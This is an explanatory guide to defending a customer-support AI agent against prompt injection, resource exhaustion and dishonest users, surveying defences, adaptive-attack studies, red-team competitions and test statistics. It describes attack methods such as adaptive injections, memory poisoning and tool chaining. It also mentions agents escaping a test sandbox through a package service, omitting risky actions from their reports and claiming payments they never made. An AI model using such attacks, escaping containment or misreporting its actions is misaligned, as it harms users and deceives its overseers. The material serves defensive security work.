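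Limits per requester prevent one person from doing this. Let *B* be a group's daily limit and *r* the limit for each member. If *k* members use their full allowances, the others still have

*B* − *kr*.

After setting aside the customers' share, Ana has 4 million tokens for employees. If Ben uses all of his 400,000, the others still have 3.6 million. But ten employees acting together could use all 4 million. To guarantee all 20 employees an allowance, she would have to lower *r* to 200,000, which is enough for only one of the hardest tasks. The higher limit is more convenient on most days but leaves a small risk that some employees get nothing.

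Customers are harder to separate because Carla can create new email addresses. If each address counted as a customer, 20 addresses could use up the customers' million tokens. Ana should attach the allowance to a verified customer account and have all unknown addresses share a much smaller allowance. The harness must also verify the sender, or Carla could use up another customer's allowance by sending messages in their name.

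Counting usage against the requester also lets an outsider use up the requester's allowance. If a support employee asks the assistant to read Carla's email and the email sends the assistant into a loop, the loop counts against the employee's allowance. Carla could leave that employee without an assistant for the day by ruining two tasks. Lower limits for simple tasks reduce this problem, and the harness could also set aside any email that has already caused a task to reach its limit.

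People can also compete for a resource that nobody has limited. Zhou and colleagues ran legitimate work on the same GPUs as the agents under attack, and its speed fell by about half on average. In the worst case, it dropped from 5,093 tokens per second to 1,738. A daily budget doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can use it all in a few minutes. Ana also needs to limit how many tasks each requester can run at once and keep some capacity free for everyone else.

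## Making the agent resist instructions in what it reads

A budget caps what Carla's emails can cost Ana, but the assistant still reads them and may still follow instructions in them. Developers defend against this at two levels. Model-level defences train the model to ignore instructions from the wrong source, or filter outside text before the model reads it. System-level defences limit what outside text can influence, even if an attacker fools the model. Model-level defences improved a lot in 2026, but nobody can guarantee that they will work. System-level defences can give guarantees, but they usually prevent the agent from doing some legitimate work.

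### Training a model to rank its instructions

The instruction hierarchy ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. Developers teach it to models by training them on examples in which these sources conflict and rewarding them for following the higher-ranked source. If Ana's system message reserves refunds for support staff, a model that has learned the hierarchy should refuse Ben however much he insists, provided it knows that he is an engineer. It should also ignore a command in Carla's email that conflicts with the user's request.

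The hierarchy gives less guidance when instructions don't conflict. If a staff member asks the assistant to deal with Carla's email, the staff member may want it to grant the request in that email.

In adversarial training, the developer generates attacks on the model and rewards it for resisting them. OpenAI generates these attacks with a model called GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using the same approach to make Astra resist malicious instructions while still completing legitimate tasks. A model trained only to resist injections could succeed by ignoring everything it reads.

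### Marking and filtering outside text

Ana can't retrain a commercial model, but she can change what it receives. With spotlighting, the harness puts special marks around outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. With sandwiching, it repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the last instruction the model reads is the user's.

She can also put a classifier in front of the agent. This separate model, often a small one, reads each tool result first and flags or removes anything that looks like an injection. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines hardened system prompts, spotlighting and a detection service called Prompt Shields.

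Marks and classifiers both depend on how the text reads, which is a weakness against planted claims such as Carla's false refund rule.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which had shown attack success rates near zero in their original tests. They argue that those tests relied on fixed lists of attacks or on weak automated ones, so they adapted their own attacks to each defence. In most of these attacks, a program wrote some text, scored the defended model's response and used the score to improve the text. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

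| Approach | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Marking or repetition | Spotlighting, sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Optimised system prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Classifier | PIGuard | 71% |
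| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

On fixed attacks, the rate had been as low as 1% for spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

These results are close to a worst case. The attackers had a lot of computing power, and in the classifier tests they saw the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which Carla would not see. The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. RPO and Circuit Breakers were designed to stop jailbreaks, in which the user seeks harmful content, so their failure is less relevant to Carla's emails.

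MELON is a defence that depends on secrecy. It runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one in the second run. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the outside text. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this design. When given full details of the design, the attack produced text that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

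In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the contest's participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A successful attack therefore existed in every scenario, but because hundreds of people were trying, the result doesn't show how easily one person would find it.

Nasr and colleagues also suggest why the trained defences failed. In earlier research on image recognition, training a model on a fixed set of attacks didn't protect it against new ones. Training helped when it generated new attacks against the model as it learned. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red seems closer to this second method, so the failure of MetaSecAlign doesn't settle whether OpenAI's newer training works.

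Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one part of a defence, because classifiers are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. But the attacks also got past several classifiers used together.

### A cheaper attacker

An attacker with far fewer resources can still find gaps that a fixed test misses. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with an automated attacker that gets only six rounds per target. In each round, a language model reviews the best injections so far, guesses what kind of defence is active and writes a new injection. The attacker's only feedback is the number of user tasks the injection hijacked. Carla could get the same information by counting the refunds that reach her account.

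The table compares this attacker with AgentDojo's standard hand-written injection. The agent used GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | How it works | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | A language model removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits tool calls to a plan, with a model as judge | 2.6% | 6.4% |

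With no defence, AutoDojo's attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time. PIGuard roughly halved that rate, although it had looked perfect on the fixed test. It did worse against Nasr and colleagues, whose attacker had a larger budget and access to PIGuard's confidence scores, though they also used a different model for the agent.

PIGuard and Protect AI's classifier also removed useful text along with injections, which cut the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half on every model.

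A defence can also score well because the model already resists the attack. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so testing a classifier on that model with that attack would show almost nothing about the classifier.

The wording of the user's request made a large difference. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks into three kinds. In a fully specified task, the user states the action and its details, such as a new address to save. In a parameter-open task, the user names the action but leaves a detail to outside text, as when the user asks the agent to pay the amount on a bill. In an action-open task, the outside text determines the action, as when the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

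Against PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of fully specified cases and 54.2% of action-open ones, where the user leaves the agent to work out what to do from the text it reads. Ana's request that the agent look into the week's complaints and fix what it can is action-open. In such cases, an injection can pass as ordinary content, leaving little for a classifier that looks for commands to detect.

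Three system-level designs, DRIFT, Progent and ROPE, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of task. In many action-open tasks, Progent and DRIFT did this partly by permitting only tools that read data, which also stops the agent from making changes the user wanted. DRIFT lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7. AutoDojo and ROPE share some authors, so ROPE's result needs independent confirmation.

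### Injection figures in system cards

Developers now publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for its July 2026 card, and OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for its September 2026 card. Both used attacks from Gray Swan, a security company. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The figures from Anthropic's card appear in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

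| Model | Whose card | ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | OpenAI | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate differed between the companies' tests, so the tests were not the same, and Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. Astra's rate was a little under a third of Sol's on the same test, and Opus 5's was a tenth. This rough comparison suggests that Opus 5 resists injection better than Astra.

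OpenAI's test used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests in early 2026, months before Astra came out. An attacker who could adapt to Astra would probably do better. Results for Claude Opus 4.8 give some idea of how much better. On the Gray Swan benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded. In a coding environment, 7.03% of an adaptive attacker's single attempts succeeded without safeguards and 2.09% with them, according to VentureBeat's report on the model card. The settings also differ, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

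The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. In February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, also reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, a success within 200 would have been almost certain, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. An owner should therefore look for the figure measured in a setting like the one where the agent will work.

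Two of the most impressive figures may overstate how well agents resist injected instructions. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23% for Sol. But OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red's approach and used GPT-Red again in the test, so the figure partly measures resistance to a kind of attack Astra was trained against. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were independent samples of what the agent will meet, that result would still be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%.

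### How CaMeL handles a refund

System-level designs aim to protect the agent even when an injection fools a model. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before any model reads the outside text. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the approach as writing the solution as code. The agent first writes a program to complete the task, and other software can then analyse what the program does and where its data goes.

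Suppose a member of support staff has an email from Carla open and asks the assistant to refund $60 to the customer named in it. The work would go as follows:

1. A planning model receives the request and the list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program with four steps: open the email, extract the customer's name, look up that customer's account and refund $60 to it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, starts running the program. It opens the email and labels the text as outside data.
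3. The interpreter gives the email to a second model and asks for the customer's name. This model is quarantined, meaning that it has no tools. Whatever the email tells it to do, it can only return an answer.
4. The interpreter keeps the outside label on the name. The account it finds also gets the label, because the name determined which account it found.
5. Before the refund runs, the interpreter checks the call and its labels against Ana's policy. For example, she might allow a recipient from an email only if the account belongs to the email's verified sender.

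Suppose Carla has added an order to the email to refund $200 and start a GPU job. The planning model never receives the order. Even if the order fools the quarantined model, the program has no step for a GPU job, and the email can't change the $60 to $200. Rewording the order wouldn't change this, so Ma and colleagues call CaMeL structurally immune to rephrased injections as long as its policies are correct.

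Carla still controls the name. If she writes a friend's name in the email, the quarantined model may return it, and the program will look up the friend's account. Ana's rule about the verified sender would stop that refund. Without a rule like this, CaMeL would pay the friend, because the plan was to pay whoever the email named.

In the AutoDojo tests, CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but on four of the five models it also prevented the most legitimate work. The fixed plan is probably one reason. If the staff member only says "deal with this email", the planning model can't determine whether Carla needs a refund, a replacement or an apology. It could write a program with a branch for each and have the quarantined model choose between them. But then Carla's email would influence the choice, and she could ask for the branch that pays her.

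Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL also needs tools with clearly defined actions. A policy can refer to a refund tool that takes an account and an amount. But a browser agent may have only clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about those can't easily distinguish a refund from a search. One alternative they describe, ceLLMate, applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to websites, where a payment is visible whichever buttons the agent clicked.

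### Prompt Flow Integrity and information-flow labels

An agent can hide outside text from its main model without fixing the whole plan in advance. In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) split the agent into a trusted agent, which has the important tools and sees only trusted data, and an untrusted agent, which has restricted privileges and processes everything else.

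For the same refund, the trusted agent would open Carla's email and receive an ID instead of the text. It would ask the untrusted agent to find the customer's name and receive another ID for the answer. When it passed that ID to the refund tool, a guardrail would check whether untrusted data is allowed to affect this operation. The trusted agent can still choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, so it has more flexibility than CaMeL to handle a surprise, such as two customers with the same name.

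No attack succeeded against this design on either of two benchmarks. Kim and colleagues also measured a secure utility rate, which counts useful work only when the agent withstands attack. This rate was 55.67% on AgentDojo, compared with 27.84% for an ordinary step-by-step agent, and 67.79% on a set of operating-system tasks, compared with 2.63%. Since no attack succeeded, the design presumably fell short of 100% because it failed to complete some tasks. An owner would also need to know how many of those tasks the ordinary agent completes when nobody attacks it.

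Microsoft's research system FIDES, which Christodorescu and colleagues group with CaMeL, uses information-flow control. This technique attaches labels that stay with data as it moves. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced a value, and a confidentiality label records who may see it. At Ana's company, integrity labels could prevent Carla's email from determining who receives a refund. Confidentiality labels could keep customers' messages out of a GPU job with internet access.

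Labels work less well on text that a model has processed. The harness can't determine which inputs the model used, so it has to give the output the labels of all of them. If the assistant summarises 40 customers' emails, the summary and every action based on it carry all 40 customers' labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion, because data soon carries so many labels that they no longer distinguish anything. One possible remedy is to remove an input and see whether the agent's action changes, but tracking labels through a model is still an open problem. A harness can slow the spread by giving a quarantined model one email at a time.

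Owners also need controlled exceptions. Endorsement means treating a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose, as in Ana's rule about verified senders. Declassification means permitting a particular release of sensitive data. Each exception lets useful work continue, but an attacker can exploit one that is too broad.

### False data and dishonest users

An attacker can succeed without giving the agent any instructions. Kim and colleagues call this data injection and distinguish it from prompt injection. In their example, a user asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, and the agent finds a fake guide in which an attacker has included harmful steps.

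Flow control can limit such cases if the false data has to pass through a check. Suppose a staff member asks the assistant to refund Carla $60 if her parcel arrived broken. Carla writes that it did, and the quarantined model correctly extracts that answer from her email. CaMeL then follows the plan and sends the money to the customer the staff member named. The answer is labelled as coming from Carla, so Ana could require a photograph or a person's approval. But no label can show whether the parcel was broken. Training doesn't help much either, because a model that ignores every planted instruction would still act on a plausible false claim.

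Ben is a different problem because he is the user. CaMeL would plan his friend's $180 refund because he asked for it, and every value would have a trusted label. Progent would also permit the refund. Kim and colleagues treat the user as the victim, and Ma and colleagues assume the user is trustworthy, so their success rates don't apply to Ben. Stopping him requires per-call authorisation that checks his own rights.

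The instruction hierarchy may offer some protection here because it covers users who try to override the developer. Astra resisted 99.99% of such attempts in OpenAI's tests. But that figure would apply to Ben only if Ana had written a rule about refunds and the harness had identified him to the model. In that case, ordinary code could enforce the rule more reliably than the model could.

Memory can also undermine a fixed plan. If the harness gives the planning model the assistant's notes as trusted text, and those notes include Carla's false rule about returns, she has influenced the plan before it begins.

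### Robust models or secure systems

Some people at model developers think better training is making prompt injection much less of a problem. Simon Willison’s Weblog (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who was more excited by Opus 5's resistance than by any of its other test scores and called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The published results support him. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. Better training also helps Ana without her having to write policies, and it applies to open-ended tasks that nobody can plan in advance.

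*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that training isn't enough and that the harness should treat every model as untrusted. It gives two reasons. Ordinary language is ambiguous, so a model can misjudge what its owner has authorised, and a model's behaviour varies between runs and can change when an attacker alters the input. Adding a second model to review the first doesn't remove the weakness, because an attacker can combine text that defeats each. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

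The disagreement is partly about how many attempts an attacker gets. On the benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 350 emails, which cost almost nothing to send. The real number could be much higher, because attempts tend to fail together, or lower, because attackers adapt. A 0.2% failure rate is very good for an assistant that occasionally meets a clumsy injection, but poor for one that controls payments and accepts mail from anyone.

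If Ana removes an action from the permitted set and the enforcement outside the model works, the agent cannot take that action, whatever else she changes. Training the model to resist instructions gives no such guarantee, so she has to test its resistance again when she switches to a newer model.

System-level defences can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Critics take such incidents as evidence that capable models will find a way around any containment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the containment was incomplete. The agents could reach a shared service for downloading software packages, and that service could make internet requests for them. The reply is fair, but the incident also shows how hard it is to find every indirect route. OpenAI had also disabled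 some model-level safeguards, so the case supports using both kinds of defence.

Training can reduce failures that flow control doesn't address. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, where an agent could easily do something unintended. Without extra instructions about when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised transaction, in 18.8% of cases, compared with 3.4% for Astra. In tasks like these, the agent can make a mistake by misreading its user's request, with no outside text for flow control to label.

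Good models also make system-level designs work better. CaMeL prevents Carla's email from adding a GPU job, but it relies on the quarantined model to return the right name and on the planning model to write the right program. A more robust quarantined model gives Carla less influence over the name, and the policy limits the damage when the model still fails.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can already combine a sandbox with a reviewing model, and Claude Code also has permission rules. These arrangements are looser than CaMeL's because the agent still reads outside text and uses it to choose its next action.

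Ana can choose a different balance for each kind of work. Refunds follow the same steps every time, so a fixed plan loses little. She can also require that the recipient be the verified sender. Complaints are less predictable, so she can give them to the most robust model available, in a session where it can read and draft but has no payment tool.

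## Testing what the permissions leave open

Ana has a fixed plan for refunds and a robust model for complaints, and she needs to find out what an attacker could still get from each. Neither Ben nor Carla breaks an access rule, so she has to test for permitted actions that she doesn't want.

### The procedure in order

1. Copy the assistant exactly as it runs, with the same model version, instructions, tools, limits and stored notes. Connect the copy to test versions of the mailbox, payment system and GPU queue. If Ana removes a tool to be safe, she tests a different agent.
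2. For each requester, list the permitted actions that would be wrong. Ben must not get a refund for anyone. Carla must not get one without an approved claim, and must not get a GPU job at all.
3. Choose the attackers and give each a budget. Ana states where each attacker can write, what they know about the assistant and how many turns they have. Ben might get 20 chat messages, and Carla ten emails over several sessions, since a planted note can take weeks to have an effect.
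4. After each attack, check the payment records, the job queue and the memory file. The agent's own account is poor evidence. In the tests by Jha and colleagues, agents left about half of their risky actions out of their final reports.
5. Run legitimate tasks alongside the attacks and count how many the assistant completes. Some should resemble attacks, such as an approved refund for a customer whose email the assistant has just read.

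Ana should finish the list of wrong actions before she sees any results. If she judges each action afterwards, she may excuse a surprising refund because the assistant gave a good reason for it.

### Wrong actions under valid credentials

Writing that list is hard because most systems keep no record of what a task allows. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) describes the problem in high-performance computing, where researchers share clusters of machines and a scheduler decides whose jobs run. An agent there commonly works under its user's account. If a user who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent why a job in project A failed, an attacker's text in the job's log could lead the agent to read project B's files or launch an unrelated job. The operating system and the scheduler would record only permitted activity by that user.

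Li describes a "hijacked authorized agent" and lists five entry points for the attacker: a file the agent reads, the output of a job, a tool or its description, shared storage, and another agent. A tester has to state which entry point the attack relies on. If the attacker needs administrator access to plant the text, the tester has found an ordinary access-control failure.

Li's position paper proposes a benchmark, TaskBound, but reports no attack success rates. Each scenario combines a user's task, an explicit policy for that task, and an oracle, which is a fixed check that decides whether the agent broke the policy. An attack would succeed if the agent broke the task's policy, even though the account's permissions allowed the action.

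Ana can build an oracle for refunds by searching the test payment records for any payment without an approved claim. An oracle for complaints is harder to build. Li leaves open how users should specify the scope of exploratory work and how much the results depend on that specification. If Ana's policy forbids everything except drafting replies, almost any initiative counts as a failure, but if it permits whatever helps a customer, an unjustified refund may pass. She could ask two people to write the policy separately and see how many test results change.

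Li assumes that the user launches the agent legitimately, so the definition excludes Ben. Puppala, Hossain and colleagues cover both kinds of attacker in *Agent-Fence* (2026). They set their criteria for a security break before testing and applied them to a full record of each run. One criterion is a "wrong-principal action", in which the agent acts under the wrong identity or treats text without authority as a privileged instruction. Two reviewers independently labelled the ambiguous cases.

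Puppala and colleagues tested different agent designs with the same model, Qwen2.5-32B. The mean break rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT. The model is fairly old, but the spread is a good reason for Ana to test her own harness, because a published figure for her model in another harness could be very different from the rate in hers.

### Attacks over many turns

The number of turns an attacker is allowed can change the result more than the wording does. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated environments and attacked six models in five ways. One language model planned each attack, another carried it out and revised it in response to the agent's behaviour, and a third judged whether it had worked. An attack counted as successful only if the agent fully achieved the malicious objective. The table shows the turn limit and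 the attack success rate (ASR) for two of the models.

| Attack | How it works | Turns | GPT-5.1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | A user gradually talks the agent into the task | 7 | 59.8% | 27.2% |
| Tool chaining | A user splits the task into calls that look harmless | 20 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| Objective drifting | Planted text slowly shifts the agent's goal | 15 | 73.7% | 5.3% |
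| Task injection | Planted text leads step by step to a second task | 5 | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Memory poisoning | Planted text becomes a false memory | 12 | 51.3% | 38.8% |

Testing Claude only with task injection would have given a perfect score to a model that a dishonest user could usually lead through a chain of tool calls. Averages can hide this too. The paper gives GPT-5.1 an overall rate of 69.9%, but its five rates average 60.2%. The higher figure matches the average without task injection, which was GPT-5.1's best result.

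Jiang and colleagues also compared task injection, which takes several turns, with a single planted message that tells the agent to put the malicious task first. The single message succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 2.08% of cases, about a tenth of the rate for the longer attack. The extra turns explain only part of that difference, because the longer attack could also adapt and use the agent's reasoning, which Carla wouldn't see. But on the two models where they varied the turn limit, the attack succeeded more often with more turns, and extra turns helped more than extra rounds of rewriting.

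A tester who stops early can therefore get a low attack success rate, even though Carla can keep writing to the mailbox for months. Successful tool chains against Qwen-3 took 8.5 turns on average, so a five-turn limit would have missed many of them.

AgentLAB also leaves out the kind of case that matters most for Ben. Jiang and colleagues checked that each malicious task was harmful by having a monitor built on GPT-5.1 consistently refuse it. The monitor would probably not refuse Ben's $180 refund, because it looks like every proper refund. Ana therefore has to add cases in which the same call is right for one requester and wrong for another.

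### Two public competitions

People can find attacks that automated attackers miss. Gray Swan, the security company whose attacks developers use in their system cards, has run two large competitions that paid people to break agents.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated deployments in March and April 2025. In one deployment, the agent is a medical clerk whose tool can look up any patient, but its instructions allow it to look up only the current user. The attacker has to obtain another patient's record. This is close to what Ana needs, because the patient's identity determines whether a tool call is right.

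An attack succeeded if it made the model violate the deployment's policy. An automated judge made the initial decision, and experts could review appeals. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, caused more than 62,000 violations, and got every model to fail on every target behaviour. The headline attack success rate is 12.7% of user sessions, which corresponds to about 3.4% of attempts. Attacks through planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests.

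The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. One attack per behaviour succeeded for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and ten attacks per behaviour succeeded for nearly all of them on most models. These rates apply to an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks, and would overstate the success of someone who starts from nothing.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the successor, in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios using only planted text. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action, which code checked, and gave no sign of it in its final answer, which a language model scored. The agent had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls.

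The participants succeeded in 8,648 of their 271,588 attempts (3.2%). Those successes were 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts they submitted for judging. Attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded most often (8.5%), and those against Claude Opus 4.5 least often (0.5%).

These rates leave out harmful actions that the agent disclosed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, and its response also passed the answer check in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. The 16% figure would be more useful to Ana, because the money is gone even if the assistant tells a staff member that it has just paid Carla.

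The 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5 is also less reassuring than it looks, because it mostly reflects how often participants failed while searching for an attack. They still broke the model in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again, so someone who has found a working attack can expect to succeed far more often than the 0.5% suggests.

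Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because the attackers saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. This did give them an advantage over Carla. But the rates average over beginners, failed drafts and uneven effort, so a skilled attacker could exceed them.

The two competitions can't show whether agents became safer between 2025 and 2026. They used different models and scenarios, defined success differently and calculated their success rates from different totals.

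### How results mislead

Some experiments count a breach as soon as the model issues a forbidden call, even if a check outside the model blocks it. Ana needs both the number of attempted calls, which measures how well the model resists, and the number of completed effects, which measures how well the whole system does. Puppala and colleagues' break rates mix the two in another way, because 31% of their breaks were violations of the agent's state or objective, such as a planted instruction in memory, which may not have led to any outside effect.

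Tests that measure only the final outcome can miss failures. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested systems in which one agent coordinates several others. Even when another agent contradicted a risky response, the coordinator acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average. The score for final harm was still low. An owner who saw only that score would not know how often luck or a later step had prevented the damage.

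A defence can look complete when it is tested only against a fixed set of attacks. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) present AEGIS, a system that monitors agents on computing clusters. Limits derived from the agent's task detected 75% of the attacks, and adding signatures, which match known attack patterns, raised detection to 100%. Li, Niu and colleagues note that attackers can evade signatures by disguising these patterns, so detection may fall back to 75% against attackers who do this.

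An assistant can also have a low ASR because it is incompetent, like the Gemini model that often failed to use a resource even when it hadn't refused. Ana can detect this by having an authorised person request every action on her list. If the assistant can't submit a GPU job for an engineer, its failure to submit one for Carla is little evidence that it is secure.

A defence can get a perfect attack success rate (ASR) of 0% by blocking everything, including legitimate work such as reading tool results. In AgentLAB, a classifier that looks for instructions in tool results cut the ASR of task injection against GPT-4o from 79.9% to 12.7%, but Jiang and colleagues didn't report how many legitimate tasks the agent still completed with the classifier on.

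*CredLeakBench* (2026) avoids this mistake in its tests of whether agents give away passwords and other credentials. In some cases, a fraudulent message refers to a task that the user does need to complete. The agent has to ignore the message's link, find the genuine site and finish the task there, so an agent that only refuses fails. Ana's equivalent is a false refund rule in an email from a customer who also has a valid claim.

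To check that legitimate work is finished, Ana should use the same method she uses to check for harm. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that a marker in the transcript can't independently verify that a legitimate task was completed. The assistant may write that it has paid a claim when the payment system has no record of the payment.

For *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) generated 120 attack scenarios in each of seven areas of risk, first tried them on a baseline agent, and replaced any that drew no concerning response. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but results such as a 65% privacy risk are therefore not estimates of how often an agent fails. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells this kind of testing.

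### What zero successes can show

If all *n* attacks fail, the formula for repeated attempts also works in reverse. The 95% upper bound is the largest success rate *p* for which the chance that every attack fails, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is still at least 5%:

*p*ₘₐₓ = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

ScopeGate's trials found no bypasses in 29 calls and none in 48. At 95% confidence, these results would be compatible with true bypass rates of up to 9.8% and about 6%, respectively. For larger numbers of calls, *n*, the upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

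| Independent attacks, none successful | 95% upper bound on *p* |
|---|---|
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 48 | 6.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the last four of these sample sizes and calculates how often a flawed model would pass. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1% chance of passing a 313-prompt test without a failure. Even the largest set in that review, 2,100 prompts, is too small to rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

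The formula also requires independent trials. ScopeGate's 29 calls all came from one adaptive attack, and *Cortex* counts an adaptive attack with several passes as one trial with a fixed budget. By that rule, the 29 calls are a single trial and the upper bound is 95%, which provides almost no information. ScopeGate is also deterministic, so repeating a call adds nothing, and Ana would learn more by reading its rules.

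Attacks on the same task may succeed or fail together. If Ana runs 300 attacks on 30 tasks and none succeeds, the formula gives a bound of 1.0%. But if all ten attacks on a task always have the same outcome, she has only 30 independent results, and the bound is 9.5%.

Medical researchers use the same formula for side effects that nobody has observed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. Ana should likewise ask whether she checked the memory file as well as the payments, and whether she ran enough later sessions for a planted note to take effect.

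A drug trial can recruit patients who resemble the people who will later take the drug, but Ana can't draw a random sample of future attacks. Attackers will choose their attacks, and will change them once they learn what fails.

The probability *p* depends on the attacker as well as the agent, so a bound of 9.8% holds only for attacks chosen in the same way as the test attacks, with the same knowledge and budget. Of the selected attacks from the 2026 competition, none that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who had only those attacks would have calculated a low upper bound for Opus. Yet the attacks that had worked on Opus in the competition worked on it again at least half the time.

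More trials with the same attacker make the bound smaller but don't remove this limit. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) similarly argues that a statistical certificate that excludes a high failure rate does not establish that an attack mechanism is absent. Ana therefore gains more from adding a different kind of attacker than from running the same one another thousand times.

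### The figures a test report needs

A usable report on Ana's assistant contains:

- the versions of the model and harness, the permissions and limits, and the date of the test
- each attacker's foothold, knowledge and budget of turns, and whether they could adapt
- the number of independent trials and of separate tasks
- attempted calls and completed effects, each as a count out of the number of trials, with a 95% interval
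- how often an authorised requester got the same action
- the TSR with and without the defences, including tasks that resemble attacks
- the share of trials that ended in a technical failure

*PACE* (2026), a paper on controlling agents' tool calls, is a useful example of how to report several of these figures. It gives its result against adaptive attacks as a count with a Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that works even for small counts. Where several attacks share a task, it estimates uncertainty by resampling whole tasks. It reports timeouts and similar faults separately, since counting a crashed run as a blocked attack would make the defence look more effective than it was, and it moves any result with a fault rate above 5% out of the main table. It does not combine success rates from benchmarks that define success differently.

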